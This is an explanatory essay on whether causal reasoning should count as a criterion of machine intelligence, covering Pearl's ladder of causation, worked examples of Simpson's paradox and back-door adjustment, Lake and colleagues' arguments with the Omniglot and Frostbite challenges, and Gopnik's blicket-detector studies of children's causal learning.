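# Causal reasoning as a criterion of machine intelligence

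## What a causal model is, and what it means to make one a criterion of intelligence

Causal reasoning is the ability to work out what causes what. People use it to tell a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it, to predict what an action will change, or to judge whether an accident would have happened anyway. Some artificial intelligence researchers treat it as a criterion of intelligence because they think a machine that only picks up patterns lacks something that thinking requires. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), is a well-known version of this view. It argues that machines that learn as people do must build causal models of the world, and that the neural networks of the day (webs of simple computing units that learn by adjusting their connections) mostly did not.

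A causal model represents which things cause which others and can be used to predict what happens when something changes. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, developed much of the mathematics for such models. He wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that only a few decades earlier, scientists had no equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

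### Three levels of causal question

Pearl ranks questions about cause and effect in three levels, which many writers call the ladder of causation.

Two things are associated when observing one changes the probability of the other. A shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely than others to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its receipts without knowing why. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y among the cases where X holds.

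Intervention means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. Suppose the shop doubles the price of toothpaste. Receipts from earlier weeks when the price was high are a poor guide to how customers will respond, because whatever raised the price then, such as a shortage that hit every shop in town, may also have changed what customers did. Pearl writes do(X) for setting X, so P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X happen.

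A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, Joe left college after two years, and we want to know what he would earn had he finished. The answer has to take into account his actual salary, which is some evidence of his talents and luck. Pearl writes the probability of a counterfactual as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

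The order matters because answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below. Someone who knows what sales would have been had the price been double also knows what doubling the price will do. Answers at a lower level do not, in general, determine those above, and there is now a theorem proving this.

### Graphs and equations

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each running from a direct cause to its effect. The arrows that someone leaves out matter as much as the ones that go in, since a missing arrow amounts to a claim that one thing has no direct influence on another. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving how its causes and chance determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with chance left out:

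- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob setting runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat's doneness from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

Intervening on the flame means setting it by some means that bypasses the knob and the igniter, such as kerosene and a match. In the model, Flame = 1 replaces the flame's equation, and every other equation stays the same. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changes pass only in the direction of the arrows. On an ordinary evening, a guest who sees a low flame can correctly conclude that somebody turned the knob to low. If somebody had set the flame with kerosene, that conclusion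 would be wrong. This is the difference between P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)).

There are alternatives to Pearl's notation. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) covers three formal languages: potential outcomes (which give each individual one outcome per possible treatment), structural models and causal graphs. It also mentions one by the statistician Philip Dawid that uses neither counterfactuals nor structural equations. The choice matters somewhat for a test of intelligence, because anyone who sides with Dawid has less reason to require answers to counterfactual questions like the one about Joe.

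### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, half of them severely and half mildly. Doctors give a treatment to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the treatment and 40% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without it.

| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
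| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated patients, 58% against 72%. Yet every patient has either a severe or a mild case, and within each group the recovery rate is ten percentage points higher for treated patients.

This reversal happens because doctors are more likely to treat severely ill patients, who are less likely to recover with or without the treatment. A common cause like severity, which makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other, is called a confounder. Statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data, in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every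 age group.

Now suppose a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, as in a randomized trial. Severity no longer influences treatment, so the graph loses the arrow between them, and each group has equal numbers of severe and mild cases. The recovery rate is 70% with treatment and 60% without it, so treatment raises recovery by ten percentage points.

Nobody has to run the trial to get these figures, because the back-door adjustment formula extracts them from the original table. In words: take the recovery rate of treated patients within each severity group, then average those rates, weighting each group by its share of all patients. In symbols, with X for treatment, Y for recovery and Z for severity:

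P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The ordinary rate P(Y | X) averages the very same numbers, but it weights each group by its share of the patients who got treatment X, which is P(Z = z | X). Only the weights differ:

- P(recovery | treated) = 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.58
- P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.70
- P(recovery | untreated) = 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.72
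- P(recovery | do(untreated)) = 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60

The name "back-door" comes from the graph, where two routes connect treatment to recovery. One is the arrow from treatment to recovery. The other, the back-door route, runs backward along the arrow into treatment to reach severity, then follows the arrow from severity to recovery. The formula holds for any set of variables that blocks every back-door route and contains nothing that the treatment affects. Adjusting for more variables is not always safer, because some variables are colliders, meaning they have two or more separate causes. Adjusting for a collider creates an association between causes that were unrelated. For example, rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, so if we know the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler ran makes rain less likely.

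Suppose instead that the numbers in the table stay the same, but a coin flip assigns the treatment, and "severe" and "mild" describe the patients a week later. By then, 80% of the treated patients are severe, against 20% of the untreated, because the treatment has made many of them worse. Severity is now a mediator, a step on the way from treatment to recovery, so adjusting for it would hide the harm. The crude comparison is the correct one, and it shows that the treatment lowers the recovery rate by fourteen percentage points. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, no statistics could distinguish these two causal structures, because either one can generate any data that the other can.

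The causal model therefore adds assumptions that the table lacks, and those assumptions can be wrong. Pearl concedes that for a graph like the one with severity as confounder, nothing in the data could refute them, and the answer depends on them entirely. If richer patients got the treatment more often and recovered better for reasons nobody recorded, 70% and 60% would be wrong, but the table would look the same.

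Pearl argues that the reversal seems impossible because people read the percentages as effects of acting. An action that raises the chance of recovery in every group must indeed raise it overall, unless it changes who belongs to which group. On his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, he cites the paradox as proof that the brain runs on a causal calculus and not a statistical one. "Proof" seems too strong. The surprise does suggest that people interpret such figures causally by default, but in this case that leads them to misread the table, and philosophers still dispute whether Pearl's explanation is right.

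### Would she have recovered anyway?

The table and the trial both concern groups. In the original story, where severity is the confounder, we can also ask whether one severely ill patient who got the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it.

No one can see the same patient both treated and untreated, so the figures give only a range for the share of treated recoveries in which the treatment made the difference. Each severe patient would recover either way, in neither case, only with the treatment, or only without it. Those who recover either way and those who recover only with the treatment must add up to 50%, the recovery rate with treatment. Those who recover either way and those who recover only without it must add up to 40%, the rate without treatment. If the treatment harms nobody, then 40% recover either way and 10% only with it, so it made the difference for one in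 five of the treated patients who recovered. At the other extreme, nobody recovers either way, and it made the difference for all of them. Any share from 20% to 100% fits the figures, and a larger trial would not narrow this range because it would only confirm the same two rates.

Courts face this problem when they decide whether an exposure caused someone's illness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6% of unexposed people. The probability that asbestos caused an exposed person's lung cancer is then between about 45% and 100%, but an American civil court has to decide whether it exceeds 50%.

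A full structural causal model does give a single number, in three steps. Suppose each severe patient has a hidden frailty score, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and recovers untreated if the score is below 40 and treated if it is below 50. The first step infers from a treated patient's recovery that her score is below 50. The second replaces the equation for treatment with "none". The third computes her chance of recovering without treatment, which is the chance that her score is below 40, or 40/50 = 80%. So the probability that the treatment made the difference is 20%. But the frailty score is invented, and a different model consistent with the same graph and trial would give 100%.

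The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) build a sceptical case on this limit in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that more data of the same kind never removes it, that only a different kind of data or extra assumptions will, and that conclusions lose credibility as the assumptions grow stronger. They see no indication that the dominant kind of machine-learning system will outdo people here. They may be right, but the limit applies to people too, and it restricts what an examiner can fairly ask. Marking 20% as the right answer for this patient rewards agreement with a hidden assumption. A good answer would be the range, or a number together with the assumption behind it.

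### What "criterion" can mean

Calling causal reasoning a criterion of intelligence can mean any of four things, and evidence against one may not refute the others. Philosophers found much the same ambiguity in the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to count a machine as thinking if it can pass for a person in typed conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the possible readings of that proposal.

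Causal reasoning could be *necessary* for intelligence, so that nothing without it is intelligent. Pearl holds this view, at least for human-level intelligence. He writes that learning machines need the guidance of a model of reality like those used in causal inference. He also wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not met before, such as a ban on cigarettes. A newer machine could make that remark outdated without refuting the claim that causal reasoning is necessary. Refuting that claim would take a system that everyone agrees is intelligent and that has no causal model, but it is unclear what counts as having one. If an explicit graph is required, most people may not qualify. If any inner state that yields the right answers about actions is enough, the claim becomes hard to refute.

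Causal reasoning could be *sufficient* for intelligence, so that anything with it is intelligent, but hardly anyone should accept this. The grill's three equations are a causal model, and they aren't intelligent. Hitchcock (2018) reports in *Supplement to Causal Models* that, for a causal graph with unmeasured variables, Pearl's do-calculus, a short list of rewriting rules, yields every intervention probability that ordinary conditional probabilities can express. A modest program can apply such rules without being any more a mind than a pocket calculator is. The philosopher Ned Block raised a related worry about behavioural tests with an imaginary creature, Blockhead, that finds each of its responses in a huge look-up table. A table big enough for a lifetime of conversation is physically impossible, but one for a few thousand exam questions is not.

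On a weaker reading, causal reasoning is a *sign* of intelligence. It makes intelligence more probable, but other evidence can outweigh it. Alternatively, causal reasoning could be *part of what "intelligence" means*. In *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, Hertzberg uses football to explain the difference. A roar from the stadium is good evidence of a goal, but a goal is the ball crossing the line while in play, and anyone who denies that has misunderstood the word.

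The causal criterion does badly as a claim about what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and none of them mentions causes. Their own definition is the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A defender can reasonably answer that achieving goals takes knowledge of what one's actions will do. But this is an argument that intelligence requires causal knowledge, not that such knowledge is part of the word's meaning, and it needs premises about environments and goals that are not in dictionary definitions.

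According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing considered passing his test sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so he did not offer it as a definition of thinking.

### Human-like intelligence and intelligence

A second ambiguity is whether the criterion applies to intelligence in general or only to human-like intelligence. Lake and colleagues call model building the hallmark of human-level learning, and they restrict their argument to AI that tries to emulate human cognition or draws inspiration from it. They call other approaches perfectly reasonable and say their article has little bearing on them. They also cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds.

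Popular measures of machine intelligence blur the distinction between being intelligent and thinking or learning the way people do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, measure progress toward it against ten human cognitive faculties. Such comparisons show how well a machine performs, but not how it does so. A machine might match a good epidemiologist at spotting confounders after reading more text than any person could in a thousand lifetimes. That would be strong evidence that it is intelligent, but hardly any evidence that it learns the way people do.

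### The positions and what divides them

Lake and colleagues hold that human learning consists of building causal models and that machines meant to learn like people should do the same. Developmental psychologists cite young children, who work out causes from a few trials and their own experiments, as an example that machines have yet to match. Pearl and his followers argue mathematically that a system with only associations cannot answer questions about interventions, however much data it has. Their opponents argue that causal knowledge comes with general competence, so a system that does well on enough different tasks must already have it.

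These views differ on several questions. When a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, the basis of current AI assistants) correctly answers that smoking causes cancer, has it reasoned, or has it recalled a sentence that thousands of people have written? Given an unfamiliar graph and a table like the one above, can it calculate the answer, 70% against 60%? Can it learn by acting, choosing experiments that reveal a graph it hasn't been given?

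The remaining question is whether people are the right standard. Most people who see the treatment table for the first time would advise against the treatment or would not know how to interpret the table. If that is typical, making the same mistake does not make a machine less human-like, and a machine that never makes it meets a standard that most people do not.

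## Lake and colleagues: learning as the building of causal models

Lake and colleagues deliberately chose people as their standard. By 2016 neural networks had come close to people at recognizing objects in photographs and had beaten them at many simple video games. The four cognitive scientists asked whether the networks learned the way people do, and they thought not. They argued that networks had become very good at recognizing patterns, while people build models of what produces the patterns. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article in 2017 alongside 27 commentaries, some of which bear directly on whether a causal model is the right requirement.

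### Pattern recognition and model building

In the pattern-recognition approach, prediction comes first. A system goes through many examples, each with a label or a score, and finds the features that go with each label or with high scores. In the model-building approach, learning means building a representation of the world that explains the examples. Prediction is only one use of this representation, which also lets a person imagine what could have happened but didn't, or plan how to bring something about.

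In terms of Pearl's ladder, Lake and colleagues want a learner that can answer questions on all three levels. Data on a lower level do not in general settle questions on a higher one, so the learner also needs some assumptions. One can read the article's list of "core ingredients" as a list of those assumptions.

Infants already have two of the ingredients. One is intuitive physics: by two months, infants expect an object to go on existing, to move along a smooth path and not to pass through other objects. Lake and colleagues favor the idea that people mentally simulate objects and forces in a rough way, much like a video game's physics engine. Such a simulation matches quite closely what adults predict about whether a tower of wooden blocks will fall. It can also handle new questions, such as what would happen if some of the blocks were glued together or made of lead. PhysNet, a neural network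 from Facebook, also predicted whether towers would fall, doing as well as people on photographs and better than people on computer-generated images. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn this one task for towers of two to four cubes.

The other is intuitive psychology. Suppose one character heads for a box and another gets in its way. Infants and adults tend to see the blocker as hindering, and a simple rule would capture that. But if the first character is a villain, or the box holds something dangerous that the character doesn't know about, then blocking is good, and the rule needs more and more exceptions. An observer who treats each character as a planner with goals and beliefs can handle these cases by changing the guess about what the characters want and know.

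The remaining ingredients concern learning. Compositionality means making new ideas out of familiar parts, as when someone sees an unfamiliar vehicle as two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. Learning-to-learn means that learning earlier tasks speeds up learning later ones. The last is causality, which Lake and colleagues think ties the others together. They regard infants' understanding of physics and psychology as causal models too, and they describe learning as extending those models and building similar ones for other domains.

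Pattern recognition still has a role. People grasp a new scene in a fraction of a second, but inference in a rich model is slow, so Lake and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn to predict the likely result directly, avoiding most of the computation.

### What the authors mean by "causal"

Lake and colleagues define causality differently from Pearl. Their definition starts from generative models, which can produce new examples of the data as well as label them. A discriminative model of handwriting maps an image directly to a label by learning P(label | image). A generative model learns P(image | label), which it can use to make new images or to infer the label by Bayes's rule.

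Lake and colleagues call a generative model causal when the way it produces data resembles, at an abstract level, the way the world produces them. Some neural networks turn random numbers into convincing pictures of handwritten digits, but people don't write digits that way, so Lake and colleagues put these networks at the less causal end of a "causality spectrum". A program that moves a pen is more causal, and one that also modelled the muscles of the hand would be more causal still.

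Pearl's test is whether a model gives the right answer when someone sets a variable, whereas this one is whether the steps inside the model resemble the steps in the process it represents. A model often passes both. In a model made of pen strokes, for instance, one can delete a stroke and see what letter remains. But a model can also pass Pearl's test with little resemblance to what it represents. The three equations for the gas grill include neither heat nor pressure, yet they still give the right answer when someone sets the flame with kerosene. Resemblance also has no clear threshold, because "at an abstract level" leaves open how abstract. That vagueness does little harm in advice to engineers, but it would be a problem in a criterion of intelligence, since two examiners could look inside the same machine and disagree.

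Lake and colleagues argue that causal knowledge helps people learn. They borrow an example from the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin. Wood and money both burn, but "flammable" belongs much more closely to our idea of wood, because of what we use wood for. Causes also explain why "can fly", "has wings" and "has feathers" occur together, and a learner who knows the reason for a cluster of features can tell which ones to expect in the next example. Lake and colleagues contrast this with captions that a neural network wrote for photographs, which often got the main objects right but missed the forces at work or what the people were trying to do.

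### Learning a letter from one example

The best evidence for the programme comes from handwriting. In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, presented an algorithm called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which learns a character from an unfamiliar alphabet after one look. It represents the character as a small program for drawing it. The program has several layers:

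1. At the bottom is a library of simple pen movements, which BPL gets from recordings of people drawing characters in other alphabets.
2. A few movements in a row make a stroke.
3. Relations fix how the strokes connect, for instance that one begins where another ends.
4. The strokes and their relations together are the program for one character.
5. Running the program draws the character, with small random variations each time, and turns the drawing into black and white pixels.

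Learning a new character means going through these steps in reverse, from the pixels to the program. Bayes's rule does the work:

P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the image is a plus sign and only two programs could have produced it. One draws two long strokes that cross, and the other draws four short strokes outward from a single point. Both would produce the image equally well, so P(image | program) is the same for both. But if pairs of crossing strokes are nine times as common in the background alphabets as four-stroke stars, the two-stroke program has a probability of 90%.

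Much of the difficulty of learning a character from one example is that the example can't show how much the character varies between writers. BPL also uses the background alphabets, which contain many drawings of each character, to learn how much strokes usually vary. Once it has a program, BPL can recognize a character by comparing how probable each candidate program makes the new image. It can also run the program again to produce a new example, read off the strokes, or recombine parts into a new character that would suit the same alphabet.

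The recognition test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A person or machine sees one image of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 images by another writer, all from one alphabet. People got at most 4.5% wrong, and since they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, they could probably do better. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, give these error rates for the machines, including a newer kind of network that they retrained themselves:

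| Background training | BPL | Simple convolutional network (2015) | Prototypical network (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 alphabets, 964 characters | 3.3% | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 alphabets, about 150 characters | about 4% | 23.2% | 30.1% |

In their 2016 article, Lake and colleagues stressed the five-alphabet result, in which people and BPL both had an error rate of about 4%, against 23% for the best neural classifier of the time. They thought five alphabets closer to what a person brings to the task, since most people know one or a few alphabets and perhaps a few hundred character-like shapes. BPL also did well at drawing new examples of a character. Judges who had to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and only 3 of the 48 did reliably better than chance.

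This result is impressive, but it does not isolate the effect of causal modeling. BPL had recordings of the pen's movements, while the networks had only pictures. Its designers also built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, which the networks would have had to discover. They concede that BPL starts with some structure that people might learn. The strongest evidence that the causal part matters is that BPL got worse when its designers removed any one of its three learning ingredients, but a different kind of system may not need the same ingredients.

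The Characters Challenge, as Lake and colleagues called it, was to build one system that does all of this as well as people do. Many researchers used the dataset, but mostly for recognition, and mostly in a version where the 20 characters come from different alphabets and are easier to tell apart. They also rotated the training characters to create more, up to an effective 4,800. On this version, networks soon reached error rates of 2.5% to 6%. One network reached 1.5% on the harder version, where all 20 characters come from one alphabet. This was well below the human error rate, but only after training on 3,856 characters and randomly distorted copies of them. By 2019, no new algorithm had attempted all five of the challenge's tasks, and Lake and colleagues judged the challenge far from solved.

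*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) also remarks that most published work had gone to the easier version. In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) offered a harder replacement for Omniglot because recent methods were almost perfect on the original. Networks thus came close to mastering the recognition test, but with far more practice than a person gets, and researchers mostly left aside the question of one flexible system. Whether that counts against the 2016 argument depends on how much the amount of practice matters.

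### Learning to play Frostbite

The article's other challenge, the 1983 Atari game Frostbite, also concerns practice. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. The player must get inside the finished igloo before time runs out, while avoiding birds, bears and cold water.

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a program called the deep Q-network (DQN) on 49 Atari games, using only the screen and the score. It reached human level or better on 29 of them. On Frostbite, it scored less than 10% of what a professional player did, despite about 924 hours (38 days) of play against the professional's roughly two hours of practice. Improved versions reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score, but they still learned slowly. The version that reached 83% was at 19% after 116 hours and below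 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

Two of the article's authors, Ullman and Tenenbaum, then tried the game. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 20 minutes of practice each had a session that clearly beat the professional's average of 4,335 points (their best scores were 7,810 and 6,710). The authors call this test informal, and it had only two players, both cognitive scientists with a stake in the result. Still, hardly anyone would doubt that people pick up such a game in minutes. The figures are from 2016, and later game-learning systems have needed far less play.

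The article's list of new goals is more informative than the scores. Someone who can play Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest score, or for the score closest to 300 without going over. They can also try to beat a friend by only a little, die as fast as possible, finish each level at the last moment, touch every floe exactly once, or teach the game to someone else.

DQN can't do this without retraining, and the reason lies in what it stores. For each screen s and each possible action a, it learns one number, Q(s, a), the total score to expect from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. Leaving out chance and a discount on later points,

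Q(s, a) = points now + the highest Q available on the next screen

DQN learns to predict only the total points, not the next screen, even though the total depends on that screen. When the goal changes, the points change, and every stored number is wrong. A player who knows where each jump leads keeps that knowledge and only has to plan again. DQN might appear to meet a few of the new goals. For example, if the goal were to die quickly, always choosing the action with the lowest number would probably work. But a running total of points doesn't include which floes the player has already touched.

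In Pearl's terms, DQN goes beyond association, because it learns from its own actions and Q(s, a) is a prediction about an intervention. But it predicts only one effect, the score, while the person has learned what actions do to floes, igloos and birds. The Frostbite example therefore supports the claim that DQN has narrower causal knowledge than the person, not that it has none.

A reviewer objected that DQN and people were solving different tasks, since people arrive with years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this supported their point, since people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people shouldn't either. That is fair, but it changes the argument. If the difference lies in what a learner brings to the task, then a network with enough varied experience might bring the same things. Lake and colleagues sympathized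 with that hope but doubted it, because they thought the usual way of training, which gradually adjusts the connections in a fixed network, might never produce such knowledge, however much data one used.

### From ingredient to requirement

The 2016 article claims less than others have used it to support. Lake and colleagues limit their argument to human-like systems and take no position on whether the ingredients are innate or learned, or on whether engineers should build them in. They expect future neural networks to have these ingredients in some form. They say their list is incomplete and that the full project must have language at its core.

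Lake and colleagues list causality as an ingredient of human-like intelligence, but neither of their challenges tests for it directly. A system that performed every task in the Characters Challenge without representing anything like a pen stroke would still meet the challenge, and it would show that they were wrong about what meeting it takes.

Later writers, including some of the original authors, made the claim stronger. In their 2019 report on Omniglot, Lake and colleagues described the earlier article as conjecturing that compositionality and causality are *essential* to doing all the tasks with one system. Machine-learning researchers have since credited the 2015 BPL paper with conjecturing that a generative approach may be necessary for learning from as little data as people do. Pearl went further and held that human-level intelligence requires a causal model.

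Even if people learn by building causal models and machines would benefit from doing the same, it doesn't follow that intelligence requires such models, since there might be another route to it. In the 2016 article, the only support for ruling out other routes is Lake and colleagues' doubt about how far ordinary training could go, which they presented as a doubt. Several commentators did not share it, including Hansen and colleagues and researchers at DeepMind, who thought that networks could acquire causal knowledge without anyone building it in.

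### Cats, steel boxes and fragments

In *Causal generative models are just a start* (2017), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus agreed that complex reasoning needs rich models, but they thought Lake and colleagues' idea of a model was much too narrow. Someone who knows cats will recognize a cartoon cat, a marble cat and a cloud that looks like a cat, even though quite different processes produce them. Most people know little about how sculptors work or how clouds form. Children easily tell cats from dogs without any idea of how an embryo turns into one or the other.

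Davis and Marcus extend the point to letters, the kind of material BPL was built for. Children recognize letters well before they can write them properly, so it seems doubtful that reading a letter depends on a model of how someone wrote it. Davis and Marcus allow that Chinese may be different, because drawing the characters helps people memorize them. The evidence from children counts against treating such a model as necessary for recognition. It does not refute BPL as an account of how adults learn new characters, since a child who can't yet control a pencil may still have some idea of strokes.

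Their objection to the physics engine uses the example of a closed steel box with some small creatures inside. If you carry the box around and it stays closed, the creatures will stay in it. Anyone can predict this without knowing what the creatures are, how they move, what shape the box is or where it is going. A simulation could not start without most of those details. People seem to rely instead on the constraint that solid things don't pass through solid walls. Similarly, when you see someone pick up a telephone and dial, you can guess that they want to talk to somebody without knowing whom or why.

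By the article's definition, the person with the steel box is apparently not reasoning causally, because nothing in their head generates the creatures' movements. By the broader definition, a causal model is whatever represents what causes what and predicts the result of a change. The person is reasoning causally in this sense, because they know that shaking the box won't let the creatures out and that opening the lid might. So the objection seriously weakens the version of the criterion that requires a simulator inside the machine, but leaves the version based on questions about the effects of actions more or less intact.

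Davis and Marcus also point out that the simulator is sometimes more accurate than people are. The physics engine that fits people's judgments about falling towers would also correctly predict the behavior of a balance beam or a gyroscope, which obey the same laws. But people often get the balance beam wrong, and most find gyroscopes baffling. The 2016 article describes the engine in our heads as approximate and incomplete, but it isn't clear why a rough simulator would do fairly well on a tower and then fail on a simpler beam.

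The psychologists Chater and Oaksford take this further in *Theories or fragments?*. Most people feel they understand how a crossbow or a fridge works until someone asks them to explain it, and then they give only a few sketchy pieces. Our intuitions about heat or probability also contradict each other, so no consistent theory could contain them all. Chater and Oaksford think knowledge is more like case law than science. People settle each new case by linking it to earlier ones, and the results are coherent locally but not overall.

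Lake and colleagues replied to the commentaries in 2017. They identified three main disagreements, all of them old debates in the field: coherent theories against fragments, nature against nurture, and symbolic against sub-symbolic representations. They preferred to look for a way past these debates rather than take a side. Their original article did leave some room for fragments. It describes a new Frostbite player as having a series of small insights (jumping on a floe changes its colour, changing colours builds the igloo, birds cost points) and combining them into a causal understanding of the game.

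On that description, theories and fragments differ mainly in how far the assembly has got. People can assemble much of a causal model of a game in 20 minutes, but most never finish one of a fridge. If a test of causal reasoning required one consistent model behind all of a machine's answers, people would fail it too.

### Thinking with people

Lake has since compared the causal judgments of language models with those of people. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), Collins, Sucholutsky, Tenenbaum and colleagues changed the goal from imitating human thought to collaborating with it. They want AI systems to be "thought partners" for programmers, doctors or writers. They argue that a good partner understands the person, is understandable to the person, and shares an accurate picture of the world with them.

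Collins and colleagues keep much of the older programme. They still want systems that build explicit, structured models of the world, and now also of the human user, and they still favour writing those models as probabilistic programs. Their tools include learning-to-learn and causal knowledge, and they add the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, which can explain some systematic mistakes.

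Neural networks have a larger part than before, and language models are now used alongside the explicit models. But the group did not expect larger language models to be enough by themselves. They wrote that the systems of 2024 imitated human behaviour accurately without robustly simulating human thought. They also argued that engineers should explicitly design systems to understand, because understanding that emerges from training for other purposes might be brittle.

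In 2016 the main argument for explicit causal models was that people learn so much from so little. The newer work has a different goal, and its argument is largely that two partners need to understand each other and work from a shared picture of the world. That is a good reason to want such a model in a colleague, but a machine without one could still be very intelligent.

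## The argument from how children learn causes

The two adults who learned to play Frostbite in 20 minutes already knew a lot about jumping, ice and bears. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how people acquire such knowledge. She and her colleagues think young children learn somewhat as scientists do, by forming theories about what causes what, acting to see what happens, and changing the theories when the evidence goes against them. They argue that AI systems that learn from text and pictures do none of this.

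The psychologist Jean Piaget had called preschoolers "precausal". Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004), in *A theory of causal learning in children*, proposed instead that children from about two years old build "causal maps". An animal with a mental map of a maze can find the food from a new starting place, which an animal that has only memorized a route can't do. Similarly, a child with a causal map can watch events she has no part in and then produce an effect by an action she has never seen. Gopnik and colleagues call this kind of new intervention the hallmark of a causal map. They use causal graphs to describe what children's minds compute. They leave open how the brain does it and don't claim that children have little graphs in their heads.

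### The blicket detector

To study how children learn causes, psychologists need a cause that no child has met before. The blicket detector is a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. A hidden experimenter controls the box, though neither children nor adults guess this. Gopnik and David Sobel used it in three studies with children aged two to four, reported in *Detecting blickets* (2000). Even the youngest sometimes decided whether to call a block a blicket by its effect on the box rather than its colour or shape. Children rarely called a block a blicket when it merely accompanied the light without causing it.

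In a later experiment, three- and four-year-olds saw block A set off the box, then saw block B fail to, and then twice saw the two together set it off. So the box went off all three times A was used and two of the three times B was used. In a comparison task the blocks had the same success rates, but the experimenter always tested them separately, so B set off the box twice by itself.

| | Children who called A a blicket | Children who called B a blicket |
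|---|---|---|
| B worked only alongside A | 96% | 41% |
| B worked by itself, two times in three | 97% | 81.5% |

Children therefore discounted B when A's presence could explain the light, rather than just counting successes. Children of 30 months did much the same when they had to pick one block, choosing A 78% of the time in the first task and about half the time in the second.

To test whether the children had only learned to connect the word "blicket" with the music, the experimenter put B on the box, where it did nothing, and took it off again. She then put A on, which started the music, set B down next to it and asked, "Can you make it stop?" Although no child had seen the music stop because a block came off, the children took away only A 75% of the time. When B had also worked by itself, they took away both blocks half the time, more often than they did anything else. Gopnik and colleagues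 knew of no comparable result with animals, and wondered whether Pavlov's dogs, having learned that a bell leads to a shock, would ever think to silence the bell.

### Could simple association explain it?

A child might get these results by keeping a running score for each block. The best-known rule of that sort, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, adjusts the score V of every block on the box after each trial:

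change in V = r × (outcome − total score of the blocks on the box)

The outcome is 1 if the box lights up and 0 if it doesn't, and r sets the speed of learning. Suppose r = 0.25 and A and B together light the box twice. Each block's score rises from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.375. If A then goes on the box alone, B's score stays at 0.375 whether or not the box lights up, because B isn't there.

Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik ran this sequence with three- and four-year-olds. When A alone failed to light the box, the children always said that B was a blicket. When A alone succeeded, they said so only 31% of the time. They had changed their minds about B after a trial without B, which the rule doesn't allow.

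Bayes's rule does allow this inference. In a warm-up the children had seen that about half of all blocks were blickets. If one blicket is enough to light the box, then after A and B light it together there are three equally likely possibilities: only A is a blicket, only B is, or both are. B is a blicket in two of the three. If A then fails to light the box alone, B must be a blicket. If A lights it alone, "only B" is ruled out, and the chance that B is a blicket falls back to the 50% suggested by the warm-up. In that case the youngest children said yes to B exactly half the time. The group as a whole said yes less than half the time, so their answers shifted in the right direction but too far.

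This result is good evidence against the 1972 rule, but not against every associative explanation. Gopnik and colleagues concede that a modified rule can explain it, and that rats may show something similar in conditioning experiments.

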